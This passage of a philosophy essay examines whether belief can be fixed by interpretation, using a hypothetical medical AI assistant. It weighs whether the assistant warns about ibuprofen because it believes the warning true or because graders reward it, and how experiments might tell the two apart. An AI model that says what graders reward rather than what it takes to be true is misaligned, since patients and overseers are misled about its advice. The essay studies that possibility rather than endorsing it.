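- For not-X, the probability becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the desirability becomes −1/0.5 = −2.

Multiplying probability by desirability gives 0.5 for X and −0.5 for not-X on both interpretations. The nurse interprets the assistant as more confident that the patient will stop, and compensates by interpreting it as caring less about good news and more about bad news. With these constants, des′ goes up whenever des does, so every other proposition also keeps its place in the ranking. However many of the assistant's preferences the doctor and the nurse discover, those preferences will fit both interpretations equally well.

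If preferences are all that the numbers have to represent, this disagreement passes the test and is merely one of scale. Yet the doctor says the assistant has no idea whether the patient will stop, and the nurse says it thinks he probably will. With three possibilities, they can even disagree about which is most likely. Here the nurse uses c = 1 and leaves the other constants as they were:

| What the patient does | Doctor: probability | Doctor: desirability | Nurse: probability | Nurse: desirability |
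|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −2/3 |
| Stops taking ibuprofen | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Halves the dose | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

On both interpretations, the assistant most wants the patient to stop and least wants him to carry on. But according to the doctor, it thinks he is more likely to carry on than to stop, and according to the nurse, it thinks the reverse. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that such reversals are possible for any two logically independent propositions, unless their probability multiplied by their desirability is close to zero. In one of their examples, the propositions are "snow in London and a successful career" and "snow in Copenhagen and a successful career", which are both desirable because of the career. Karla, their version of Lewis's Karl, may surely think one of them more likely, but her preferences do not reveal which.

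Such a large difference is hard to regard as harmless. Fahrenheit and Celsius, by comparison, never disagree about which of two days was warmer. Which outcome someone expects is one of the first things we ask about her beliefs, and the company that makes the assistant has good reason to ask it. If that question has an answer, preferences alone do not determine what an agent believes. Someone could still insist that only preferences are real and that comparisons of confidence, like the claim that Tuesday was twice as warm as Monday, depend on the choice of scale.

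However, this does not make belief relative to the doctor or the nurse personally. Each can calculate the other's figures, and both can see that the assistant's preferences support the two sets equally.

### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Decision theory seemed to offer interpretationists a way to avoid relying on anybody's idea of charity. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence will interpret Karla differently if each of them tries to be charitable. If an interpreter could instead calculate Karla's beliefs from her preferences, it would not matter who did the calculation. They argue that every existing representation theorem fails to deliver this, in at least one of three ways:

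- Underdetermination: the theorem leaves several probability functions that disagree about which propositions the agent finds more likely.
- Inapplicability: the theorem requires so much of an agent's preferences that no actual agent comes close to satisfying it.
- Inaccessibility: the theorem requires preferences or other attitudes that an interpreter could not discover from the physical facts alone.

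The underdetermination in Jeffrey's theory also affects the interpretation of language. Davidson's interpreter has to know which sentences Karla holds true before applying charity to them. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true when she gives it a probability above 0.5. If one probability function gives two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an equally good function reverses them, the interpreter cannot tell which one Karla holds true. The interpreter therefore cannot tell which translation makes more of the sentences Karla holds true come out true.

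Leonard Savage's theory fixes a single probability function, but only by assuming preferences among a very wide range of acts. For every possible consequence, there has to be an act that produces it whatever else happens. A later version by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two such acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that even two is too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, one of her options would still need to have the same consequence whether or not the meteorite struck. Savage's theory also has a problem of access, because the theorist draws up the list of acts and consequences, and that list may not match the options as Karla sees them.

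Other theories require the interpreter to know more. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions the agent is more confident of. These facts would settle the dispute between the doctor and the nurse, but an interpreter cannot work them out from preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Someone might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef, there will be beer". We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson deny that any choice would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

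One reply open to an interpretationist is to suppose that desirability has no upper or lower limit. The constant c must then be 0, because any other value would make c·des + d negative for some proposition, and with c at 0 the probabilities cannot change. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unbounded preferences, and doubt even more that having beliefs requires them. They also consider whether the naturalness of properties could help, but see no reason why one probability function should be more natural than its rivals.

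A more promising reply is to apply all the constraints on interpretation at once. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that Lewis's principle of charity comes too late to help, since an interpreter can't judge whether Karla's beliefs are reasonable without already knowing Karla's evidence and prior beliefs. That is a serious difficulty for an interpreter who works in stages. But Lewis was asking what determines Karla's beliefs, not in what order anyone could discover them, and two equations can fix two unknowns even if neither does alone. If the patient has just written that he will stop taking ibuprofen, charity favours the nurse's 0.6 over the doctor's 0.4. The interpretationist would still have to explain, in physical terms, what makes that message part of the assistant's evidence. The reply also brings back charity, which depends on what the interpreter finds reasonable and which decision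 theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The interpretationist could also look for comparisons of confidence inside the agent. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's interpreter knows all the physical facts, including those about Karla's brain, so she might find Joyce's comparisons there even though she can't find them in Karla's behaviour. But the interpreter would need a reason to count some brain state as confidence, and a physical description of the brain doesn't supply one.

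Finally, one could accept that Karla's beliefs are much less determinate than we suppose. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that most of them are determinate, and someone who rejects that assumption can still accept their results about the theorems. But rejecting it means denying, in a great many ordinary cases, that a person thinks one thing more likely than another. That is implausible for people, though perhaps less so for a language model. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not claim to rule out every decision theory, but they call the prospect of finding a suitable one bleak because its conditions would have to be weak enough for ordinary agents to meet but strong enough to fix their beliefs.

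### Measuring a language model's preferences

With people, a simple bet can separate belief from desire. Herrmann and Levinstein describe offering someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. If she chooses the bet on P, she presumably thinks P is more likely, because a dollar is worth about the same to her either way. We know of no prize that would serve the same purpose for a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein also think it unclear whether language models have preferences at all, and wrote in 2024 that the models did no long-term planning. Coding agents, which plan and act on their plans, now give interpreters many more choices to study. But the doctor and the nurse already agreed on every preference, so more choices of the same kind would not have helped them.

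Suppose the company asks the assistant thousands of times which of two outcomes it prefers, then assigns each outcome a number so that a larger gap between two numbers means a more consistent choice. Adding 10 to every number leaves the gaps unchanged, so the choices don't fix a zero point, and picking one is as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Gambles raise a more serious problem. If a question describes a treatment with a 50 per cent chance of success, the company has to assume that the assistant accepts those odds. If the assistant puts the chance at 75 per cent, the fitted numbers will misrepresent how much it wants success. The numbers are also assigned to descriptions of outcomes, so a high number for the patient's recovery could mean that the assistant wants him to recover, as on T, or that it takes this to be the answer graders would accept, as on G.

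### What propositions have that numbers lack

Unlike the number 32, a proposition is about something, and what it is about affects what it helps to explain. If we explain that a pond froze because the temperature fell below 32°F, we can substitute 0°C and the explanation remains the same. If we explain that the assistant warned the patient because it believed that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, we can't substitute a proposition about graders without changing the assistant's reason for the warning, what would show that it was mistaken, and what evidence ought to change its mind.

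Davidson would reply that this confuses a state of mind with the thing we use to identify it. Just as numbers play no physical role in the pond, sentences need play no psychological role in the believer. The assistant's state explains the warning, and the doctor's sentence only picks out that state. This reply is convincing for the English speaker and the French speaker, whose sentences have the same truth conditions and logical relations to other sentences. It is less convincing for T and G, whose sentences do not. If Davidson dropped the requirement that truth conditions stay the same, more interpretations would count as rescalings of one another, but he could no longer explain why the state is a belief about one thing and not another.

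Weight and belief also differ in what we can state without using a measuring scale. The facts behind "a pound" and "7,680 grains" are about which objects balance each other, and anyone can report them without numbers. To show that T and G are two scales for one belief, somebody would have to describe that belief in terms that favour neither. The doctor and the auditor can agree that the assistant tends to write a certain sentence when a patient asks about ibuprofen, but this neutral description leaves out what, if anything, the assistant believes about the patient's kidneys.

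## Byrne's interpretivism: one ideal interpreter for everyone

If T and G are not two scales for one belief, the doctor and the auditor really do disagree. An interpretationist could still avoid relativism by naming one interpreter whose verdict on the medical assistant counts for everybody, so that anyone who disagreed with her would be wrong. Byrne's interpretivism is an exact version of this view. He states it in order to reject it, and thinks his objections together refute it.

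### The biconditional

According to interpretivism, we can know a priori, for any subject and any proposition p, that:

the subject believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject.

On this view, the assistant could have beliefs without anyone interpreting it, even during a conversation that no one ever reads, provided that an ideal interpreter would attribute them. Interpretivists also claim it is a priori that an ideal interpreter would get beliefs right, meaning that we can tell this just by thinking about the concept of belief. An actual interpreter might also be so skilful that she never gets anyone's beliefs wrong, but we would have to discover that about her.

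The philosopher Mark Johnston calls concepts that work like this judgement-dependent. He and Wright developed the idea separately, and colour is the usual example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out Wright's version. Someone with normal eyesight looks attentively at an apple in good light, such as outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Anyone who has the concept of red knows that, in these conditions, the apple is red if and only if the observer judges that it is. Squareness is different because we can measure a tile's sides and angles, and we know only from experience that careful looking and measuring give the same result. An observer's judgement about the tile therefore reflects its shape rather than determining it.

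If belief is like squareness, even the best interpreter only detects beliefs reliably, and she could still be wrong about what the assistant believes, so interpretivists have to show that belief is like redness.

Wright goes further and claims that our best judgements determine what colour things are. Byrne sees no obvious reason to treat either side of such a biconditional as more basic than the other. In the case of belief, both sides are about belief, since the interpreter's attributions are beliefs of her own. So he doesn't take interpretivism to explain what beliefs consist in. Without that aim, an interpretivist can accept that the ideal interpreter's beliefs also match what an ideal interpreter would say, which makes the threat of regress less serious than it is for the relativist.

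### An interpreter who is right by definition

If we defined the ideal interpreter as whoever attributes exactly the right beliefs, the biconditional would be only trivially true. In the same way, we could make the number of stars in the galaxy depend on the judgement of an ideal counter, defined as someone who never miscounts. Wright therefore bans "whatever it takes" conditions, and Byrne accepts the ban. His interpreter must not start with a list of the subject's beliefs and desires, so nobody may tell her that the medical assistant wants to inform patients.

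Wright thinks that, for moral concepts, a description of the ideal judge assumes some of the facts that her judgement is supposed to settle. His example is the judgement that a remark was culpably insensitive. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a reliable judge would have to know the speaker's motives and the foreseeable consequences, and to accept the right moral principles. The description of the ideal judge therefore depends on which principles are right, which is itself a moral question.

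An interpretivist would have the same trouble if she said that the ideal interpreter gives charity and simplicity their correct weights. On Lewis's view, the criteria for a good interpretation are part of what belief is, so which weights are correct is already a question about belief. To respect the ban, the interpretivist has to describe the weighting in some other way. The obvious suggestion is that the ideal interpreter weighs the criteria as people ordinarily do.

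### Tying the interpreter to people as they actually are

Byrne uses the example of moral goodness to show how an interpreter can follow human practice without bringing relativism back, even though practices can change. If the ideal observer is an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if people had made different moral judgements.

Wright treats colour similarly. If everyone became colour-blind, people would judge colours differently, but the colours of things need not have changed, because the judgements that count are those of observers whose eyesight is normal as things actually are. The same reasoning applies to the assistant. People in a society where everyone grows up reading chatbots' answers as bids for approval would favour G, but if our actual practice favours T, they would be wrong about the assistant. Likewise, Curry's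 deacon could not have been right about the parishioner both before and after he changed his view of faith.

This deals with practices people might have had, but not with differences among the practices they do have. Normal colour vision varies little enough for "the normal observer" to pick out a standard. It is doubtful whether any way of interpreting language models is normal in that sense, since philosophers still disagree about whether the models believe anything. The people in the imaginary society could also tie the ideal interpreter to their own practice, and G would then be correct by their standard. An interpretivist can consistently answer that they would be using a different concept of belief and would not be contradicting us, but this answer works only if we share a single practice.

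### The Homely Interpreter and the Radical Interpreter

Byrne identifies two quite different candidates for the ideal interpreter. He calls the first the Homely Interpreter and associates her with Dennett. She is an invisible onlooker who attributes beliefs by the same largely unspoken methods as the rest of us, but never misapplies them. Her concentration is unlimited, her senses work perfectly and she makes no mistakes about non-mental facts. She knows about any sweating, blinking or reddening ears that ordinary people would treat as relevant. Byrne imagines her at home, watching films of the subject from hidden high-resolution cameras.

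The second candidate is Davidson's Radical Interpreter, who starts with only data about which strings of words a subject produces and in what circumstances. Davidson also tells her which sentences the subject holds true. Byrne doubts that Davidson is entitled to this, since holding a sentence true is already a state of mind, but grants it for the sake of argument. Unlike the Homely Interpreter, she need not observe the subject and could work in her laboratory from a file of the complete data. The Homely Interpreter could do little with such a file, because our everyday methods depend on perceiving people. Byrne compares giving the Homely Interpreter the file to describing the patches of colour on a canvas to someone and asking whether the painting is beautiful.

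Neither Byrne nor anyone else has applied these two interpreters to a language model, but they could disagree about the medical assistant. The Homely Interpreter reads the warning about ibuprofen as an ordinary English sentence about kidneys. In everyday life, we take fluent and mostly accurate advice at face value unless we have a reason not to. She finds the answers mostly true and attributes medical beliefs to the assistant, as T does.

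The Radical Interpreter can't assume that "kidney" means kidney. When she interprets "es regnet", she relies on the rain, which affects both her and the speaker. Davidson thought that we find out what a child means by "table" in the same way, by looking for the common cause of the child's response and our own. But there is no kidney that both the assistant and its interpreter are responding to. She can trace the assistant's responses back to a large amount of text and a long series of scores from graders. If she takes the scores to be the cause that matters, she will interpret the sentence about ibuprofen as being about what graders accept, as on G.

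Both verdicts are open to challenge. Ordinary people become suspicious when an adviser earns a bonus for saying certain things, so the Homely Interpreter might count the training records as relevant and abandon T. The Radical Interpreter might find that G requires too many roundabout meanings. But as long as the two interpreters could differ, appealing to "the" ideal interpreter doesn't settle the dispute, because the doctor can choose one and the auditor the other. They would then disagree about which method of interpretation has authority.

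One argument for the Homely Interpreter is that "belief" is an everyday word, so everyday practice should govern its use. A Davidsonian could reply that everyday practice assumes that the words are already understood, which is what the doctor and the auditor dispute. Interpretivism itself provides no way to choose. Byrne allows that there might be several ideal interpreters, which leaves open whether they would agree.

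### The believer as judge

The privileged judge could also be the believer herself. On Wright's account of intention, someone intends to go shopping if and only if she judges that she does, provided that she has the concept of intention, attends to the question and is not deceiving herself. We may presume that she is not deceiving herself unless we have evidence that she is, such as behaviour that doesn't fit what she says.

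Hossein Khani, in *Intention and Judgment-Dependence*, argues that Davidson's view is much closer to Wright's than to the one Byrne attributes to him. Davidson thought that a creature needs actual interaction with another creature to acquire concepts. But once it has them, it can mean something by its words without anybody interpreting them, as long as others could. On this reading, interpreters only keep track of facts that the speaker's own judgements settle. Davidson denied ever having argued that every language is radically interpretable, and Byrne could not reconcile this denial with Davidson's other writings. Khani's reading fits the denial, but it fits less easily with Davidson's statement that what a fully informed interpreter could know is all there is to learn.

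Making the assistant its own judge would not help the doctor and the auditor. They would have to know what it judges its own intentions to be. Its written statement "I want to inform you" is evidence of this only if it is sincere, and its sincerity is part of what they disagree about. The proposal also requires the subject to have concepts of its own. Davidson would not credit a system with concepts merely because we find it useful to treat it as a rational agent. According to Hossein Khani, an account that makes the interpreter the judge suits philosophers who demand less of the subject, perhaps including Dennett.

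### Believers who confuse or escape their interpreters

Byrne directs his first objection only at the Homely Interpreter, who has to observe her subject. A believer might give off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near, so she would miss many of his beliefs. We can't just ask how she would interpret him without the rays, because certain beliefs might produce them by a law of nature, and without the rays he would lack those beliefs too. Another believer might be invisible, too small to see, or so large that nobody could observe more than a little of him. If we gave the interpreter astonishing powers of perception, a believer could have them too. He might believe, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him, and he would notice her and drop that belief as soon as she began to observe him.

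Johnston noticed the same difficulty about colour. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. We have to turn on the light to judge its colour, but then it turns green. On Wright's solution, if the conditions are good, then the chameleon is green if and only if the observer judges that it is. An interpretivist could similarly say that, if there were a suitably informed ideal interpreter, the subject would believe that p if and only if she attributed that belief to him. Byrne replies that this leaves out the beliefs of anyone who is not being interpreted, and that it doesn't help with the rays, since the interpreter would still be confused.

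Byrne does not discuss language models, so we have to infer from how they work whether his objections apply to them with more or less force. The objection about a believer who escapes observation has less force, because a model responds only to its input. Its makers can record everything the assistant computes during a conversation and study the recording later, and the assistant cannot detect this unless something in its input reveals it. They can also question a copy without affecting the original conversation.

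The confusing believer is more of a problem. Training has rewarded the assistant for answers that people like, so if it misleads its readers, it may well mislead them all in the same direction. The Homely Interpreter has few other clues, because the assistant has no facial expressions or bodily reactions such as sweating. The numbers inside the network are observable, but people have no everyday method for reading beliefs from them.

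### The problem of actuality

Byrne's second objection applies to both interpreters. It starts from the walker who glimpses a rabbit, shows no sign of it and soon forgets it. Afterwards he may sincerely say that he saw no rabbits. An interpreter who knows only how he moved and what he said may then wrongly conclude that he never believed there was a rabbit, although he would have told a rabbit hunter about it.

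Even if the interpreter looked inside his head and found an image of a rabbit on his retina and a light bulb marked "rabbit" shining in his brain, we could not know a priori that this would enable her to discover his belief. She needs to know what he would have done, but Byrne sees two problems with telling her. We can't tell her what he would have believed in other situations, because we have no more right to give her those beliefs than his actual ones. And if we tell her only how he would have moved and what he would have said, she no longer resembles the interpreters that philosophers describe. Neither an ordinary person nor an anthropologist has a vast stock of facts about what people would have done that nobody could gather by watching them. Byrne concludes that any argument for interpretivism that starts from interpreters of either kind must be mistaken.

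This objection is weaker for a language model. Suppose a patient tells an AI assistant that he has only one kidney and then asks when the clinic opens, and the assistant gives him the opening hours. To find out whether it had registered the remark, its makers can restore the network to its state before his question and ask instead which painkiller he should take. If the assistant now advises against ibuprofen because he has one kidney, the new question plays the same role as the rabbit hunter. A model's choice of words is partly random, so they would repeat the test many times. The results are strings of text, which anyone can record without first attributing beliefs to the assistant.

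The makers still have to decide which of the countless possible questions count, and Byrne raises the same difficulty for people. Asking a question can also change what it is meant to detect, as the light changed the chameleon. Perhaps the assistant drew no conclusion about the patient's kidneys until somebody asked about painkillers. Many of these tests will not separate T from G, since graders would presumably also accept a warning to a man with one kidney. Finally, somebody who can restart her subject from an earlier moment is an experimenter, not a perfected version of a patient reading a reply. She avoids the problem of actuality because she has evidence that neither the Homely Interpreter nor an anthropologist has.

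The rabbit case is also awkward for relativists. If the walker definitely had the belief even though everyone who watched him would deny that he had it, then what he believed does not depend on their verdicts. A relativist who accepts Byrne's description of the case has to make belief relative to something about interpreters other than their verdicts.

### The problem of language

The ideal interpreter must also understand the subject's language. Byrne argues that if we give her this knowledge, we tacitly give her facts about the subject's beliefs too. If we don't, the Homely Interpreter may never acquire it, because there is little reason to think that an idealised version of you, placed in China with only everyday methods of interpretation, would have to be able to learn Chinese.

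The Radical Interpreter has a better chance, as learning languages is what she is for. Byrne looks for a proof that she must succeed and reconstructs one from a brief passage in Davidson:

1. If someone speaks a language, it must be possible for others to know what its sentences mean.
2. Our reasons for thinking that we understand a speaker rest in the end on observation.
3. What we observe is behaviour.
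4. So it is possible to learn any language by observing one of its speakers.

Byrne first objects to the third premise. If "behaviour" includes making statements and acting for reasons, then the interpreter has been given facts about the subject's mind. If it covers only bodily movements and which sentences the subject holds true, then it is far from obvious that this is all we observe. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the others who know the language might have known it all along without learning it from anyone. The conclusion is also too weak, because an interpreter might be able to learn a language from some of its speakers but not from the one she must interpret, who may hardly ever talk.

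I think the objection is no weaker for a language model. It might look weaker because the assistant will answer as many questions as an interpreter asks, and it answers in English.

The assistant writes English, but G's defender denies that its sentences mean what they mean when a doctor writes them. An interpreter who uses her knowledge of English to read the assistant has therefore already accepted much of T. This is Byrne's charge of smuggling, and it has more force here than with human speakers, whose grasp of ordinary words nobody seriously doubts. An interpreter who starts without English also has less to go on than Davidson's traveller, because she does not share surroundings, such as the weather, with a system that only exchanges text.

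### An interpreter who is only human

In a note, Byrne worries that interpretivism is anthropocentric. The ideal interpreter is an idealised human being, so interpretivism seems to imply that there could be no believers whose language humans could not interpret. Davidson argued for this conclusion. Byrne suspects that Davidson's own paper can be used to argue for the opposite conclusion, which would count against any interpretivism of Davidson's kind.

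*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* (2022) illustrates the worry with bees, which can see ultraviolet light. We would not want to deny that creatures with such eyes have beliefs about ultraviolet colours merely because we can't see those colours. An interpreter who knows some optics can attribute these beliefs, but the paper argues that once we allow her that knowledge, we have no principled reason to keep any evidence from her.

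Interests raise a similar problem. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him, and the paper suggests that this is because lions care about different things. A correct interpretation of a lion should reflect the lion's interests. If interests peculiar to the interpreter counted, the theory would become relativist. The doctor cares about medicine and the auditor about scores, so each could claim that the interpretation which serves them is correct. The paper allows the interpreter only the interest in truth that every agent shares. That avoids relativism but gives no basis for choosing between T and G, since beliefs about kidneys and beliefs about graders can both be true or false.

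Anthropocentrism is a smaller problem for a model that learned from human writing and answers in English than it is for lions, at least as far as the model's words are concerned. It is a larger problem if the network also distinguishes things for which people have no words. Interpretivists would then have to deny that the model has beliefs about those things, or else give the interpreter more than human powers. But the less she resembles real people, the less reason there is to say that she follows actual human practice, which was what kept the facts fixed. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, reports that Krzysztof Poslajko draws a similar dilemma from Byrne, in which the only alternative to such an interpreter is to deny that people ever attribute beliefs wrongly. Mölder, in *Mind Re-ascribed*, prefers to do without an ideal interpreter.

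### Guaranteeing only some beliefs

Most of these objections concern beliefs the interpreter would miss. Byrne therefore considers a weaker thesis, on which a subject has every belief the ideal interpreter would attribute to him but may also have others. The walker's belief about the rabbit would not be a counterexample to this thesis.

Byrne thinks that the weaker thesis fails too, because the interpreter can also attribute beliefs that the subject lacks. A man looks at a cup on a table in good light, says that there is a cup there and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He almost certainly believes what he says, but he might think that someone is tricking him with an illusion and be playing along to hide that he has noticed. Byrne admits that this is a little wild, but an interpreter whose attributions are supposed to be guaranteed correct must be able to rule it out, which requires knowing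 what the man would have done in other circumstances. If she knows only what he actually does, she will have few firm opinions about what he believes, and if she needs to know more, the problem of actuality returns.

For the medical assistant, G is a plausible alternative. It describes a system that says all the right things about kidneys for another reason, and the assistant's makers did train it on graders' scores. Reruns could rule out some versions of G. But if T and G remain equally good interpretations, a careful interpreter will attribute neither the belief about kidneys nor the belief about graders, and the weaker thesis then implies nothing about which belief the assistant has.

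Suppose instead that the interpreters are less careful, so that the Homely Interpreter settles on T and the Radical Interpreter on G, and that a belief is genuine if either of them attributes it. The result is stranger, because the assistant would then have beliefs about kidneys and beliefs about graders. This is not contradictory, since under the weaker thesis an interpreter's failure to attribute a belief does not show that the subject lacks it. The doctor would be right about what the assistant believes, and the auditor would be wrong only in what he denies. But this view requires two privileged interpreters, and Byrne's cup example shows why neither deserves such trust.

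The last position Byrne considers guarantees even less. It says that if an ideal interpreter would judge that something has beliefs and desires, then it has some, whatever they may be. He connects this with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a questioner by typed messages that it is human. Byrne sees no reason why the machine should have to pass for human, when it could just convince the questioner that it thinks. He suspects that no convincing counterexample to this position exists, but also that its appeal rests on a discredited style of argument, which infers that there are other minds from the fact that you are a perfect example of one. That argument is even less persuasive for a language model, which is not a perfect example of another mind. The doctor and the auditor also already agree that the assistant has beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who could tell them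 only that would not settle their dispute about ibuprofen.

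## Whether ideally informed interpreters would converge

An interpretationist who cannot defend one privileged interpreter for everybody may still hope that the choice of interpreter would not matter. According to the convergence reply, belief looks relative only because real interpreters lack some of the evidence. The doctor and the auditor can therefore prefer different interpretations without making a mistake, but any two competent interpreters who had all the evidence would settle on the same interpretation, which would be the best one for everyone.

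### From shared files to new experiments

After exchanging files, the doctor and the auditor still disagree, but each now knows that the other's interpretation also fits 950 of the 1,000 answers. They need new evidence, so they tell the assistant that graders now reject the warning about kidneys. The assistant should then drop the warning if G is correct, but not if T is. They repeat the experiment with other drugs and wordings. If the assistant nearly always drops the warning, both of them should become more confident in G.

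The doctor can fall back on the revised T, which says that the assistant wants to inform patients but trusts the graders about medicine, because it also predicts that the warning will disappear. To test this further, the doctor and the auditor could tell the assistant that the graders know the warning is true and reject it only because their employer told them to. An assistant that trusts the graders about medicine should then include the warning again, while one that just wants to give accepted answers should leave it out. If the assistant leaves it out, the doctor can still keep her interpretation by supposing that the assistant did not believe what it was told about the employer.

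Each such repair makes her interpretation more complicated or makes the assistant less reasonable, and the auditor may find the result unacceptable before she does. So the convergence reply succeeds only if some experiment defeats every repair, or if competent interpreters agree about how much complexity or unreasonableness is too much.

### The Bayesian version

Bayes's rule shows how much evidence can do. Let the doctor begin at odds of 4:1 for T against G, which means she thinks T four times as probable as G, and let the auditor begin at 1:4. These starting odds can represent the different weights they give to charity and simplicity. When evidence arrives, each of them applies the same rule:

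new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on T ÷ probability of the evidence on G)

If both interpretations allow for lapses on 5 per cent of questions, they make the record of 1,000 answers equally probable, so the record doesn't change the doctor's or the auditor's odds. If the assistant then drops the warning, and this result had a probability of 80 per cent on G and 4 per cent on T, the result favours G by 20 to 1.

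| | Doctor's odds, T:G | Auditor's odds, T:G | Doctor's probability for G | Auditor's probability for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4:1 | 1:4 | 20% | 80% |
| After the 1,000 answers | 4:1 | 1:4 | 20% | 80% |
| After the experiment | 1:5 | 1:80 | 83% | 99% |
| After a second, independent experiment of equal strength | 1:100 | 1:1,600 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The doctor's odds on T are sixteen times the auditor's in every row. The evidence never removes this initial difference but makes it matter less and less.

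This works only if they agree on how probable each interpretation makes the evidence. Suppose the doctor thinks that an assistant with real medical beliefs would still give way half the time when someone mentions graders. For her, the result then favours G by only 1.6 to 1 (80 per cent against 50), so her odds on T fall from 4:1 to 2.5:1 and she still prefers T. Both must also start without ruling out either interpretation, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

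### What the merging theorem guarantees

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states it for two agents who begin with different probabilities, P and Q, and then observe the same endless stream of data. The theorem requires that every event with probability zero under P also have probability zero under Q, a condition called absolute continuity. If it holds, then with probability 1 under Q, the two agents' forecasts merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, each agent is certain that their forecasts will merge.

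Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, gloss the condition as agreement on what events are possible. That is more demanding than it sounds, because the events include whole infinite sequences. Suppose the doctor is certain that the assistant lapses on exactly 5 per cent of questions in the long run, the auditor is certain that the figure is 4 per cent, and both treat each answer as independent of the others. They agree that any finite run of answers could occur. But each gives probability zero to the long-run rate that the other expects, so their forecasts never merge. (*Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that a weaker agreement, restricted to the near future, is possible in many cases without absolute continuity.)

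The doctor's forecasts mix T and G in a ratio of four to one, and the auditor's mix them in a ratio of one to four. Both mixtures rule out the same outcomes, so the condition is met, and the theorem guarantees that the doctor and the auditor will come to expect the same answers from the assistant.

The guarantee covers only predictions. Suppose T is revised until it gives every possible observation the same probability as G does. The doctor and the auditor then make the same forecasts before seeing any data, however they weight the two interpretations. But her odds stay at 4:1 and his at 1:4 forever, because every observation multiplies them by 1. Adding observations from inside the network does not help if the two interpretations also give those the same probabilities. To converge, the doctor and the auditor would need a reason other than evidence to prefer one interpretation, such as simplicity,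 and they would have to weigh that reason in the same way.

### Davidson on triangulation

Davidson had an argument for a single answer that does not depend on how much evidence interpreters gather. He used the word "triangulation" for the exchange in which two people respond to the same thing in the world and to each other's responses. As Curry reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

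1. People get the idea of an objective truth from communicating with one another.
2. To communicate, they have to recognise that they occupy one world, whose contents either of them may be wrong about.
3. Other people's beliefs are among those contents.
4. So if two interpreters disagree in substance about what somebody believes, at least one of them is mistaken.

On this view, if the priest and the deacon disagree about their parishioner, they have to accept that one of them is wrong. Otherwise, they do not count as attributing beliefs to her at all. Davidson applied the principle even to interpretations that predict equally well. He held that one of them would still make the believer more intelligible as a rational agent and would be the correct one. If he was right, there is a correct interpretation even in the case that the merging theorem leaves open.

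The argument is weakest in its final step, because a shared world can contain relational facts. A shop may be near the priest's house but far from the deacon's, and the two men can discuss this without supposing that one of them has misjudged the distance. Curry thinks belief is similar. After a long conversation, the priest and the deacon might agree that the parishioner believes in the resurrection on the priest's conception of belief but not on the deacon's, and this would be as public a fact as any other. A Davidsonian can answer that the two men would then no longer disagree in substance. That reply saves the principle, but the principle then no longer shows that their original question had one right answer.

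Curry also denies that we can settle how intelligible someone is without considering who is trying to understand her and for what purpose. People attribute beliefs to predict, judge and regulate behaviour, and to manage how others see a person. Davidson cannot explain differences of purpose by ignorance, because complete information about a believer does not give an interpreter a purpose. On G, the assistant is single-minded about pleasing graders, while on the revised T it is an honest adviser who trusts the wrong people. Both interpretations make sense of everything it does, and the argument from triangulation does not imply that one must make more sense than the other.

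Mölder, who ties correct attributions to the standards of a community, thinks a clash between two attributions is a good reason to look for further revisions. That is sensible advice for the doctor and the auditor, but it does not show that their revisions would converge. Curry expects people to agree in most cases, because teaching, imitation and social pressure lead them to think about belief in similar ways. Such agreement reflects a common upbringing more than the evidence. It is also likely to be weakest for language models, because people have had little time to learn to interpret them together.

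### Natural abstractions

Interpreters might instead agree because minds that study the same world end up with the same concepts. Quine's second translator thinks in terms of undetached rabbit-parts, but real people hardly ever do. In AI safety, the claim that a wide variety of minds would form roughly the same concepts is called the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that bears on it. They begin with Quine's problem that two models of the world can make the same predictions and have radically different internal structures. A latent is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The temperature of a gas is an example, and it has two useful properties:

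- Mediation: once we know the temperature, the details of one part of the gas reveal nothing further about a distant part.
- Redundancy: we can work out the temperature from any one part alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it has both properties. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each explains the connection between the parts with a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers, whichever latent Bob chose. No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete details of one part as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from that part alone.

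The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. One batch nearly determines which side comes up more often in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. It follows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often.

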